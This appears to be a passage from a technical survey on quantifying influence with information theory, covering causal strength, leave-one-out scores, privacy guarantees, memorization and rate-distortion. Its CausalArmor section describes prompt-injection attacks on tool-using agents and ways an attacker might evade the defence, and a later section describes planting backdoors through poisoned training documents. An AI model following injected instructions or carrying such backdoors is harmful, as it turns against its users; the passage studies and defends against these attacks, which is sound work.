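strength(X → Y) = Σ p(x,z) p(y|x,z) log₂ [ p(y|x,z) / Σ p(x′) p(y|x′,z) ]

The alarm is silent with probability 1 before the cut. After the cut it receives a random bit, and the probability of silence falls to 0.5, so the strength is log₂ (1/0.5) = 1 bit.

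Janzing and colleagues compare the cut to redistributing a vaccine that older people may request more often but benefit from less. Handing out the same number of doses at random breaks the link between wanting the vaccine and getting it. The strength measures how much this changes infections, given each person's age and original choice.

They proposed five postulates for a measure of strength, which theirs satisfies:

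- If an arrow has zero strength, the diagram without it must still be consistent with the data.
- If X → Y is the whole diagram, the strength equals I(X;Y).
- The strength depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on how those causes vary together.
- The strength is at least the conditional mutual information between X and Y, given Y's other direct causes.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every smaller set within it.

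When the direct causes are independent, an arrow's strength equals the conditional mutual information, so each arrow in the exclusive-or example has a strength of 1 bit. The strength can be larger when the causes are dependent, as in the alarm example.

The strength of a set of arrows need not equal the sum of their individual strengths. Suppose a system receives three copies of a fair bit and outputs the majority value. Cutting one arrow doesn't change the output, because the other two copies still agree and form a majority. Each arrow therefore has zero strength, while all three together have a strength of 1 bit.

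Janzing and colleagues don't claim that every reasonable measure must satisfy their postulates. Later work also disputes what these quantities mean. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) objects that an intervention disturbs the system, so it's unclear how far Ay and Polani's measure describes the undisturbed system. This objection is serious for someone studying a brain or an economy as it normally runs, but less serious for an AI system that strangers can write to, because a stranger's message is itself an intervention. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) adds that it's hard to state a concise causal question that information flow answers. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) warns against reading an arrow's strength as its share of the credit for the outcome, a reading Janzing and colleagues never intended.

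### Influence that belongs to no single source

In *Information Flows?*, Ryan James, Nix Barnett and James Crutchfield use the exclusive-or to criticise transfer entropy. They count something as a flow from X only if X's past alone can account for it.

In one of their examples, Y's next value is the exclusive-or of X's last value and Y's own last value. The transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, but neither X's past nor Y's past alone helps predict Y's next value. An analyst who started with X's past and then added Y's could credit the same bit to Y, so by their definition of information flow, transfer entropy overstates the flow from X to Y.

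In the other example, X and Y together determine a third sequence in the same way. The transfer entropy from each to the third is zero, so the measure does not detect their influence at all. Conditioning on the other input as well gives 1 bit from each, for a total of 2 bits of influence on an output with only 1 bit of entropy.

James and colleagues attribute both errors to the assumption that conditioning on Z subtracts Z's influence. Conditioning doesn't remove that influence, and it can add dependence that exists only when Z is known. They suspect that Ay and Polani's measure has the same problem. However, their claim that influence is overstated depends on their strict definition. In their two-sequence example, anyone who knows Y's present value and can set X controls Y's next value completely, so 1 bit is the right answer for that person.

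Paul Williams and Randall Beer offered a way to separate these cases in 2010. Their partial information decomposition splits what two sources say about an output into four parts: R, the redundant information that either source gives alone; U₁ and U₂, the unique information that only one of them gives; and S, the synergistic information that appears only when both are known. The parts satisfy

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

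I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

For the exclusive-or, S is 1 bit and the other parts are zero. If both sources are copies of the output, R is 1 bit. Conditioning on X₂ removes R but adds S, so I(X₁;Y|X₂) = U₁ + S. Transfer entropy therefore mixes unique and synergistic information.

There are three equations and four unknowns, so the decomposition needs a separate definition of one part, and researchers haven't agreed on one. A common choice sets R to the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y). Suppose the sources are two independent fair bits and the output is the pair. Each source supplies its own bit, so the natural answer is 1 bit of unique information from each. The common definition gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, because it compares only how much information each source provides, not whether they provide the same information. The number of parts also grows quickly, to 18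 for three sources and 166 for four.

In 2026 Goodall and colleagues extended the decomposition to language. They took 325 claims from student essays, each with two supporting premises, and used a language model to measure how much the premises helped predict the claim's words. Under the common definition, redundancy averaged 0.63 bits per token, unique information 0.20 and 0.19 for the two premises, and synergy 0.32.

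The synergy figure depends on how redundancy is defined, and another definition cut it to 0.15. Premises taken at random from other essays had more synergy than the real ones, at 0.51. Goodall and colleagues explain that an unrelated premise predicts almost nothing alone, so the definition counts whatever the pair predicts together as synergy. High synergy is therefore weak evidence that two passages combine in any meaningful way. The difference S − R is more reliable because the three mutual informations determine it under any definition of redundancy. It was about −0.31 bits per token for the real premises, so they overlapped more than they complemented each other.

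### Rerunning a model without one passage

Interventions are usually difficult. Nobody can rerun a day on the stock market with one headline missing. But an experimenter who has a language model's full context can delete or replace one passage and run the model again with everything else unchanged. No hidden common cause can explain a difference in the output, because the experimenter decided whether the passage was there.

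Comparing the probability of an action with and without a passage gives a leave-one-out score:

Δ(passage) = log p(action|context) − log p(action|context without the passage)

When the baseline is the answer without context, the persuasion score is the average of this quantity over all answers. The leave-one-out score applies to one action the model has chosen, so it doesn't require a distribution over contexts.

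Measuring influence by intervention requires choosing what replaces the input. Suppose an assistant books hotel A with probability 0.9 after reading a page that recommends it. The probability is 0.5 without the page and 0.1 with a page that recommends hotel B instead. The original page scores 0.85 bits against no page and 3.17 bits against the page for hotel B. A third option, suggested by the cut that Janzing and colleagues proposed, is to draw replacements from the pages the assistant usually reads and average the probabilities. This suits an audit of ordinary use. Someone investigating an attack would rather compare the page with a copy that leaves out the planted instruction, but they would already have to know where the instruction is.

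The measured influence of a passage also depends on how it is removed. Goodall and colleagues compared deleting a premise with masking it, which leaves it in place but prevents the claim's words from drawing on it directly. When they masked instead of deleting, the measured information from one premise rose from 0.84 to 6.68 bits per token, and the average synergy changed from 0.32 to −0.09. They attribute the difference to the masked words, which still take up space and shift the position of everything after them.

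Removing one passage at a time also misses interactions. If three pages give the same address, deleting any one of them changes nothing, so all three score zero, like the three copies in the majority vote. If an action needs facts from two pages, deleting either page prevents it, so each is credited with the whole effect. Testing every combination of passages would detect these interactions, but 20 passages would take over a million runs.

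If an agent's notes already contain a plan based on a message, deleting the message leaves the plan in the context, and the action may remain just as likely. The score then measures the message's direct influence on the last step but not its influence through the plan.

### CausalArmor

*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses leave-one-out scores to protect agents from prompt injection. It is based on the idea that the user's request should be the main influence on any risky action. When an attack succeeds, influence over the action shifts from the request to a passage from outside.

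The program steps in only when the agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending money or writing a file. It computes one score for the user's request and one for each tool result, and divides them by the length of the proposed output. It flags a tool result if

Δ(tool result) > Δ(user's request) − τ

where τ is an adjustable margin, zero by default. A larger τ flags more. Another language model then rewrites the flagged text to remove instructions and keep the facts. The program also blanks out the agent's reasoning from after the first flagged passage, and the agent chooses its action again.

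Many commercial models don't provide the probabilities needed for the scores, so a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, computes them instead. It can process the full context and all the shortened ones in a single batch. Using a substitute assumes that a passage that influences the small model also influences the agent. When Kim and colleagues tried different small models, those above 8 billion parameters detected most attacks, and those above 12 billion detected nearly all.

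They tested the defence on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, using three styles of attack. The attack figures below are averages over the three styles:

| Agent's model | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | Harmless tasks completed, CausalArmor | Attacks that succeed, no defence | Attacks that succeed, CausalArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.6% | 56.3% | 17.2% | 0.5% |
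| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89.4% | 82.5% | 8.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.8% | 86.6% | 6.5% | 0.1% |

With CausalArmor, the two stronger models' completion rates on harmless tasks fell by 6 to 7 percentage points, although Kim and colleagues describe the agents' usefulness as preserved. The rates fell further with PromptArmor, a defence that cleans every tool result. It stopped about as many attacks but left the same two models completing 74% and 77% of harmless tasks. When there was no attack, CausalArmor added 22% to 30% to the running time, and PromptArmor added 78% to 144%.

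A harder test used an attacker that read the conversation and adapted its text. Against Gemini 3 Pro, the attacker's success rate fell from 89% to 4%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 74% to 71%. Kim and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew which small model computed the scores could tune its text against that model, and advise keeping the choice of model secret or changing it regularly.

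The average success rate of attacks rose from 0.29% to 1.75% when the reasoning was not blanked out, because some agents carried on with plans they had written before the program cleaned the text.

The comparison between request and tool result measures where the support for an action comes from, but not whether the user would approve of it. In one test case, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and follow it precisely. The notice should strongly influence what the agent does next, so the rewriting model has to separate the landlord's instructions from planted ones. Legitimate requests like this may account for some of the lost tasks.

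Kim and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the chance that an attack succeeds:

chance of success ≤ T × M × e^−(β+γ)

T is the number of steps and M is the number of harmful actions available. The margin β is the model's preference for the user's action once the flagged text is gone, and γ is the extra margin from rewriting that text. With 10 steps and 20 harmful actions, the bound falls below 1 only if β + γ exceeds 5.3. The proof assumes both margins, which together imply that each harmful action is improbable. It therefore does not guarantee that the scores will find the right passage.

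The scores could fail if an attacker spread the attack's influence over many passages, so that none stood out. Kim and colleagues argue that this is hard to do in natural language, because an attack usually needs one decisive passage that turns the preparation into an action, and the multi-step attacks they examined had one. They leave it to future work to test removing groups of passages together.

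## Privacy: limiting what one record can do to a model

An experimenter can measure a passage's influence on a language model by deleting it from the context and running the model again. Doing the same for a training record means retraining the model, which takes far too much computation to repeat for every record. Privacy researchers instead design the procedure that produces a published statistic or a trained model so that no one person's record, whatever it contains, can change the result by more than a fixed amount. This is the most established numerical limit on an input's influence.

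### Randomized response

Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever evaded tax. Each person flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails. Everyone therefore gives their true answer with probability 3/4. A yes is only weak evidence that someone has evaded tax, because people who never have also say yes one time in four.

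The survey can still estimate the total. If a share s of people have evaded tax, the expected share of yes answers is

¾ s + ¼ (1 − s) = ¼ + s/2

so if 40% say yes, the estimate is 30%. With 1,000 people the coin flips add a typical error of about 2.7 percentage points, and with 100,000 people about 0.27.

Differential privacy turns this protection into a general definition. A procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets that differ in one record and any set A of results,

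P(result in A | one data set) ≤ e^ε × P(result in A | the other)

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and at ε = 0 the result doesn't depend on the data. In the survey, a yes has probability 3/4 if the true answer is yes and 1/4 if it is no. The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.10. By Bayes' rule, if someone knows all the other records, seeing the result can change their odds for any guess about the remaining one by at most a factor of e^ε. A neighbour who thought there was a 1% chance that someone had evaded tax would put it at about 3% after hearing a yes.

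Many procedures can't meet this standard for every possible result. A weaker version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small number δ to the right side of the inequality, which allows rare results to exceed the limit.

### The same guarantee in bits

If the true answer is a fair bit, the randomized answer carries

1 − H(¼) = 1 − 0.811 ≈ 0.19 bits

about it, where H(¼) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time. No other distribution of true answers gives more, so this is also the capacity. The privacy parameter, ln 3, converts to 1.58 bits, over eight times as much. The two differ because ε compares the probabilities of a single result under two opposite inputs, while mutual information averages over results and compares each input with the overall mix.

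Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, worked out how the two are related. They call a procedure ε-mutual-information differentially private if

max over i and p(x₁, …, xₙ) of I(Xᵢ; Y | all other records) ≤ ε nats

where Xᵢ is record i and Y is the result. Every ε-differentially private procedure satisfies this, and when ε is below 1 it satisfies the stricter limit of ε² nats. In the other direction, a small mutual information guarantees (ε, δ)-differential privacy with small values of both parameters. If the records or the results can take only finitely many values, the mutual-information version and the (ε, δ) version are equivalent, in the sense that making either one small enough makes the other as small as desired.

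The formula must condition on all other records for the same reason as in the exclusive-or example. If a survey published only whether the number of yes answers was odd, the result could carry no information about any one answer alone, but someone who knew all the other answers could use it to work out the remaining one exactly.

Cuff and Yu also point out that, because of the conditioning, differential privacy limits what a result reveals through one person's record, but other people's records may reveal the same fact. Suppose nine members of a household either all have an infection or all don't, and each gives a randomized answer about it. Someone who already knows eight of the true answers learns nothing new from the ninth person's response. But someone who knows only that all nine true answers are the same can follow the majority of the responses and be right 95% of the time.

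### Why privacy researchers avoid averages

The formula takes a maximum over all distributions of the data, as channel capacity does. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) shows that differential privacy limits the mutual information under any one distribution, but that low mutual information under one distribution doesn't imply differential privacy. A procedure could expose everyone with a certain rare disease and still leak almost nothing on average.

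Even after taking the maximum, mutual information still averages over results. Suppose a hospital with a million patients picks one at random and publishes that patient's name and entire record, which contains 1,000 bits. Each patient's conditional mutual information is at most 0.001 bits, so the procedure looks very private by Cuff and Yu's measure, even though it exposes one patient completely. No finite ε allows this procedure, because the published record would have been impossible if that patient's record had been different. The (ε, δ) version does allow it if δ is one in a million, so δ has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of records.

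A patient deciding whether to share their data wants to know what could happen to them, and they can't learn that from a low average over a million patients. ε-differential privacy gives a limit that holds for every input and every result. Maximal leakage also covers every input, but it combines all the results into one figure, which can be close to zero even if a rare result fully reveals a secret bit.

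### PAC privacy

To prove a worst-case limit, someone must find the most that one record could change the output. This is NP-hard to calculate in general, and no one knows the exact value for neural network training. Engineers therefore limit the size of each example's gradient, which is the adjustment the example would make to the parameters, and add noise at every training step. They then add up the privacy loss over all the steps, but this usually overstates the total, so they add more noise than necessary.

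*PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) returns to mutual information to avoid such proofs. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory.) In its definition, someone draws a data set X from a known distribution and releases a result M(X), and an adversary with unlimited computing power tries to recover something about X. The procedure is private if no adversary can succeed with more than a stated probability.

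Let p₀ be the adversary's best chance of success before seeing the result, and p the chance afterwards. By the data-processing inequality,

p ln (p/p₀) + (1−p) ln [(1−p)/(1−p₀)] ≤ I(X; M(X))

with the mutual information in nats. This covers every possible attack, from guessing whether a person's record was in the data to reconstructing the record. In an example from Xiao and Devadas, each record takes one of 100 equally likely values, so a guess at one record succeeds 1% of the time. If the result carries 1 nat about the whole data set, the chance rises to at most 36%. If the data set has 50 independent records and the procedure treats them all alike, the limit for any one record is 6%.

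To keep the mutual information low, they add random noise and find the right amount by simulation. A computer draws many data sets, runs the procedure on each and measures how much the results vary. For a deterministic procedure that outputs a single number with variance s², adding Gaussian noise of variance v gives

I(X; M(X) + noise) ≤ ½ log₂ (1 + s²/v)

Suppose a firm publishes a figure calculated from a random half of its customer records. In simulations the figure has a standard deviation of 2, so the firm adds noise with a standard deviation of 4. The mutual information between the published figure and the choice of records is then at most ½ log₂ 1.25, or 0.16 bits. An adversary guessing whether a certain customer was in the chosen half has a 50% chance of being right without the published figure and at most a 73% chance with it.

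To use PAC privacy, the firm only has to run the procedure many times, without examining how it works. It may also need less noise than differential privacy would require. If a procedure publishes many values that rise and fall together, PAC privacy adds noise mainly in the direction in which they vary, whereas the noise for differential privacy typically grows with the square root of the number of values.

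PAC privacy, however, depends on the distribution of the data. If the real customers differ from the simulated ones, the 73% limit no longer holds, whereas a differential privacy guarantee holds for any data. If an adversary has extra knowledge, both the starting chance and the mutual information must be conditional on that knowledge. PAC privacy therefore suits a data holder who controls the randomness, for instance by randomly choosing which records to include, better than one who has to guess the distribution.

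### How information limits overfitting

The information that a model holds about its training data also limits how much it can overfit, which means doing better on the training examples than on new ones. Let S be a training set of n independent examples and W the trained model. For an error measure between 0 and 1, the bound that Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved becomes

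average gap between error on new data and error on S ≤ √( I(S;W) / 2n )

with I(S;W) in nats. The proof compares a model scored on its own training set with the same model scored on an independent one. If the model held no information about S, the two scores would be equal on average, and the mutual information measures how far the real situation is from that one.

For example, if a developer uses 10,000 examples to pick the best of 1,024 models fixed in advance, the choice contains at most 10 bits (6.9 nats) of information about the examples. The chosen model's error rate on new data is then, on average, at most 1.9 percentage points higher than its error rate on those examples.

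Differential privacy gives a bound of the same kind. If the n records are independent and ε is below 1, each record contributes at most ε² nats to I(S;W), so I(S;W) is at most nε² and the gap is at most ε/√2. For ε = 0.1, this limits the gap to about 7 percentage points, whatever the size of the data set.

However, a model can hold a lot of information about its data without overfitting. Xiao and Devadas point out that an exact average can reveal which records went into it, if every possible selection of records has a different average. The mutual information is then as high as it can be, even though averages of large samples barely overfit. Xu and Raginsky's bound can therefore be uninformative when the mutual information is large.

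### Memorization in bits per parameter

Mutual information between a training set and a model is defined over many possible training sets, but a developer usually has one model and one set of texts. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, wanted a measure for that case and took it from data compression. A model that gives a text probability p can compress it to about −log₂ p bits. They compare the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language:

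memorization of x = log₂ [ max( p_trained(x), p_reference(x) ) / p_reference(x) ]

Memorization is the number of bits that the trained model saves in encoding a text, beyond what general knowledge saves. If the text contains a sum and its answer, a good reference model can also predict the answer, so the answer doesn't count as memorized.

"How much do language models memorize?" measures how much a model can hold by training small models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so at 11 bits per token it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The models used the GPT-2 design, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. Each trained for a million steps on data sets of various sizes, with five random seeds per size.

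The models stored nearly everything in the small data sets. As the data sets grew, the total stored levelled off at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 sequences. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so models don't use most of the extra precision for storage. These figures are lower limits, since models trained with a better method might store more.

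Later measurements suggest that the number isn't universal. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses the same approach with random labels and finds about 0.8 bits per parameter for one family of models. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that developers train on top of an existing model, and finds 2.00 bits per parameter for one of them, possibly an underestimate. The adapter results also show a weakness of the measure, which counts no memorization until a model predicts a sequence better than the reference does. On one model, the adapter cut the average code length of unseen random sequences from 1,068 bits to about 840, but no training sequence fell below the reference's 704 bits, so the adapter's measured memorization was zero.

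On real text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorized individual samples until they reached capacity. When trained on more data than that, they memorized less of each sample and learned more general patterns. If a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens spread its memory evenly, a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter would come to about 0.002 bits per token, or 2 bits for a document of 1,000 tokens.

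Morris and colleagues also predicted how accurately an attacker could tell whether a text was in the training data from how well the model predicts it. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect, they chose data sets that should give scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. The attack scored 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 0.53, 0.66 and 0.98 on one with about 124 million. They describe their predictions as generally within 1.5 points (0.015), but the predictions of 0.75 were too high by about 0.04 and 0.09. Their formula implies that this attack fails on average for most modern language models, because those models train on so much text.

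That conclusion applies to the average text, but a model can memorize some texts more than others. Morris and colleagues carefully removed duplicates from their data, whereas a phone number that appears on a thousand web pages has a thousand chances to be memorized. An average of 2 bits per document gives its owner no protection.

### Poisoned training records

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the result, whether the record contains private information or is malicious. It therefore also limits data poisoning, in which an attacker plants records in the training data to change how the model behaves. Computer security researchers likewise arrived at notions of integrity by reversing notions of secrecy.

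The limit weakens quickly as the number of planted records grows. Changing k records one at a time multiplies the possible change by e^ε at each step, so for k records

P(result in A | poisoned data) ≤ e^(kε) × P(result in A | clean data)

Suppose a model trained on clean data has a one-in-a-million chance of some harmful behaviour, and training has ε = 0.1:

| Poisoned records | Largest possible factor | Limit on the chance of the behaviour |
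|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 in a million |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million |
| 100 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 139 | over a million | none |

The formula doesn't include the size of the data set, so the limit doesn't constrain an attacker with 139 records, whether the developer trained on a million records or a trillion.

Experiments on language models suggest that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. At every size, an attacker needed roughly the same number of documents to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The largest data set was over 40 times the size of the smallest, so the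 attacker had to control a far smaller share of it. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the training text, which would make large data sets hard to poison.

A model stores less about the average document as the training set grows, but poisoned documents evidently don't lose influence in the same way. One likely reason is that they all reinforce the same unusual pattern, and little in the clean text contradicts it. The average number of bits stored per document wouldn't show this difference.

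Differential privacy could in principle stop such an attack, but only with a very small ε. To keep 100 poisoned documents from raising the chance of a harmful behaviour by more than a factor of 2.7, ε would have to be 0.01. The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record, because if each page is a record, an attacker who writes a hundred pages controls a hundred records.

### Guarantees in use

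Large technology companies and government statisticians have used differential privacy for years, but buyers of privacy software have had few standards for judging it. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody could ever re-identify a person in the database. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is the agency's advice on how to assess such claims. It includes a list of "privacy hazards", which are common mistakes in turning the mathematics into working software.

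The best-known official use is the 2020 US census. For the data that states use to redraw voting districts, the Census Bureau (2021) set a total ε of 19.61, with 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing. It had raised the total after users complained about accuracy. Taken literally, this total lets the published data multiply the odds that a guess about a person is right by up to e^19.61, or about 330 million. Odds of a million to one against could become 330 to one in favour. The total is so high partly because the parameters of separate statistics are added together, and the real privacy loss may be much smaller than the sum. According to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), it is hard to know how much protection such high values give.

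The US government has since abandoned the method for these statistics. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect in June 2026, bars the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding random noise to any statistic they publish. They must instead publish less detailed figures or, as a last resort, withhold the figures. The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026) reports that Census Bureau leaders read the ban as covering formally private methods in general.

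The department says that noise undermined confidence in its statistics. John Abowd, a former chief scientist at the Census Bureau, expects the change to reduce detail "drastically" and said most political mapmakers would probably find the new districting data unusable, according to MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). The first 2025 results of the American Community Survey, the bureau's main yearly survey, came out six weeks later than usual, according to Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo*.

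Publishing coarser figures can't provide differential privacy at any finite ε. Suppose a table gives the population of each block as 1 to 9 or 10 to 19. If a block has nine residents and one more person moves in, its published range is certain to change. Each entry may still reveal little, since a choice between two ranges carries at most 1 bit, but how much it reveals about a particular person depends on what the reader already knows.

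Language models trained with differential privacy are newer. *VaultGemma* (2025) presents a 1-billion-parameter Google model trained with this protection from start to finish, on the same data mixture as the Gemma 2 series. Developers more often apply differential privacy only to fine-tuning, which leaves the much larger pretraining dataset unprotected.

The protection costs some accuracy, as the VaultGemma team acknowledges. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) scores the factual accuracy of text that three models wrote on several groups of topics:

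| Model | AI topics | Science topics | Topics from pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B (no differential privacy) | 51.9% | 50.4% | 26.6% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 43.2% | 39.5% | 22.0% |
| GPT-2 1.5B (released in 2019) | 27.7% | 39.1% | 17.6% |

VaultGemma scored 5 to 11 percentage points below Gemma 3, and on science topics it was only 0.4 points ahead of GPT-2. Privacy may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used data from an earlier series.

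## Whether a count of bits captures the influence that matters

The mail assistant has a capacity of 1 bit per message whether its trigger phrase makes it forward the inbox or only add a star. Cases like this make some people doubt that bits are the right unit. One recent proposal tries to describe how much an AI depends on its environment without committing to bits.

### Entanglement

*Entanglement*, an essay from 2026, starts from the conjecture that an AI can't solve an important task without a lot of information about the world. It defines actual entanglement as the information about the environment that a particular AI receives while solving a task in a particular way. Minimum entanglement is the least information with which any solver could do the task.

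Suppose someone wants help with a game of chess. They could bring a robot that walks around the room and watches the game through a camera. A fixed black-and-white camera would probably do just as well, and so would a program that receives only the opponent's moves as text. The player could even reset the program after every turn and give it nothing but the current position. The essay gives no figures for these steps, but rough upper limits are easy to work out:

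| What the solver receives | Most bits it can carry |
|---|---|
| One colour image of 640 × 480 pixels | 7,372,800 |
| One grey image of the same size | 2,457,600 |
| The current position | about 148 |
| The opponent's last move | under 8 |

(The third row uses John Tromp's estimate of about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. The fourth uses the fact that no known position allows more than 218 moves.)

Resetting the program reduces the information it holds at any one time but increases the information it has to receive. Over 40 turns, a program that remembers the game needs at most about 310 bits, while one that is reset every turn may take in up to 5,900.

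The player can reduce the information a little further by hiding which of several equivalent orientations of the board is real. Once all pawns and castling rights are gone, there are up to eight, so this removes at most 3 bits. Such tricks eventually run out, and the essay conjectures that the limit is reasonably well defined. Any two facts out of four might be enough, so the limit need not be a fixed list of facts.

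The limit depends on how well the solver has to perform. If someone adding up a project's expenses can accept an error of $1,000, they can round each amount to the nearest $100, as long as there are no more than 20 amounts. Tasks also differ in how much missing information they tolerate. An AI can suggest decent places to visit if it knows only the country, the season and that the traveller likes hiking, but a tax return with one invoice missing is wrong.

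Several loopholes would make the minimum meaninglessly small. One is that a solver built for a single known task needs no information, because it can print the right answer without any input. The essay therefore defines the minimum only for a class of tasks, where the solver isn't told in advance which task it will get.

The chess player could also ask the AI for a table of the best move in every possible position, then look up the moves without telling the AI anything about the game. *Entanglement* objects that the table covers all possible games instead of one, which takes vastly more computation, and suggests comparing only solvers that stay within a fixed limit on computation.

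Or the player could ask the AI to write a chess program and then consult the program. The AI again receives no information about the game, but the program, which counts as part of the environment, receives every move. If the worry was that a well-informed AI might act against its user, the AI could write a program that does so on its behalf.

A budget for the solver's computation would have to cover the sender's as well, because the person who supplies the information can do the computation instead. The essay claims that an exact total requires every exact amount, but the user could add up the expenses and give the AI the total. A chess master could send the AI the best move in under 8 bits, and the AI would only have to repeat it.

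### Why the essay doesn't adopt mutual information

*Entanglement* treats the mutual information between an AI's outputs and the state of the environment as a candidate definition but does not adopt it. A single number may not be enough. An AI that chooses what to look at may need different treatment from one that passively receives information. Mutual information also requires probabilities, and someone may know only that the task is one of several, not how likely each one is.

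Existing measures deal with the last two worries fairly well. Directed information applies to agents that act and observe in turn, and capacity needs only a set of possible inputs. Whether one number is enough is harder to settle. A reader of the essay pointed out that in a video of a chess game, the pixels showing the pieces matter far more than those showing the table, and that Shannon entropy doesn't account for what the information is about.

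The reader's complaint is about content. It is easy to confuse with two others: that a count of bits doesn't distinguish a user's instruction from a stranger's trick, and that the count changes when someone redraws the system's boundary. Answering one of these complaints may leave the others unanswered.

### Giving bits a content

Shannon himself supplied a partial answer to the first complaint, rate-distortion theory. The analyst states how bad it is to receive x̂ when the truth is x, as a number d(x, x̂), and the largest average error D that they will accept. The rate-distortion function is the fewest bits that meet this requirement:

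R(D) = min I(X;X̂), over all p(x̂|x) with average d(X,X̂) ≤ D

In the chess video, errors in the pixels that show the table would cost nothing, so the minimum would include no bits for them.

For a fair bit that a copy may get wrong at most 10% of the time, the calculation is short. Anyone who sees the copy can recover the original if they also know whether the copy is wrong. The uncertainty that remains about the original is therefore at most the entropy of an event with probability 0.1, which is 0.469 bits. It follows that

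I(X;X̂) ≥ 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits

and a copier that flips the bit at random one time in ten needs no more than this. With an error rate of 1% the minimum is 0.919 bits, and with 50% it is zero.

Rate-distortion theory can also distinguish tasks where each error does limited harm, such as giving holiday tips, from tasks where one error can spoil the whole result, such as preparing a tax return. Suppose a message consists of 100 independent fair bits. If each bit may be wrong 10% of the time, at least 53.1 bits of information must be conveyed. If any mistake spoils the whole message, and the whole may be wrong 10% of the time, the minimum is about 89.5 bits. The same nominal tolerance therefore lowers the minimum by much less in the second case.

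But R(D) assumes a sender who knows everything relevant and has unlimited computing power. If the task is to play the best move, R(D) is under 8 bits, because the sender can work out the move first. R(D) is therefore a lower bound on minimum entanglement and can be far less than any practical solver needs. It also describes what a task requires, so it doesn't measure what a particular input does to a particular system.

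Ronald Howard took a more direct route in *Information Value Theory* (1966), where he priced information by the decisions it improves. If a is the action, u the payoff and Y the message, the value of seeing Y is

value = E[ max over a of E[u(a,X)|Y] ] − max over a of E[u(a,X)]

This is the expected payoff of someone who reads the message and then chooses, minus that of someone who has to choose without it.

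In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract. If we read his units as millions of dollars, the company's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1 million, and the lowest rival bid anything from $0 to $2 million. The company's best bid is $1.25 million, with an expected profit of $281,250. Learning only its exact cost would raise the expected profit by about $10,400, while learning only the exact rival bid would raise it by $281,250. Learning both would raise it by about $302,000, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains.

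Exact values of continuous quantities contain infinitely many bits, so for a fair comparison, suppose the company learns only which half of its range a quantity lies in. This takes 1 bit for either quantity, but the bit is worth about $7,800 for the cost and $31,250 for the rival bid.

Bits do still limit value. If the best and worst payoffs differ by U, a message with I nats of information about the relevant facts can raise the expected payoff by at most

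U × √(I/2)

Because this limit depends on the square root of the information flow, a very small flow is reassuring only if the stakes are small too. A thousandth of a bit could be worth up to 1.9% of U, which is $1.9 million for a decision about $100 million.

Howard's value of information can never be negative, because his decision-maker has the right probabilities and can always ignore a message. An assistant that mistakes a stranger's phrase for its user's instruction doesn't fit that description. To measure the harm of an attack, one has to compare the user's expected losses with and without the message, given how the assistant actually behaves. A gain function does something similar for leaks by specifying what the adversary wants. Once someone has assigned a value to each outcome, counting bits adds little, because losing an inbox does the user the same harm whether the attacker needed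 1 bit of control or 10.

Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert wanted to identify meaningful information without needing an outsider to set the payoffs. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency and non-equilibrium statistical physics* (2018), they count only the information that helps a system continue to exist. They scramble parts of the dependence between a system and its environment and check how well the system persists. The semantic information is the smallest amount of mutual information that leaves the system's persistence unchanged.

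For example, suppose an animal's memory holds 10 bits about where food is and 90 bits about the shapes of yesterday's clouds. Scrambling the 90 bits would not affect its survival, but scrambling any of the 10 would, so the semantic information is 10 bits. By this standard, the random squares that attracted the plasticity-maximising agent would contribute no semantic information unless they helped the agent survive. Information can also harm a system's survival.

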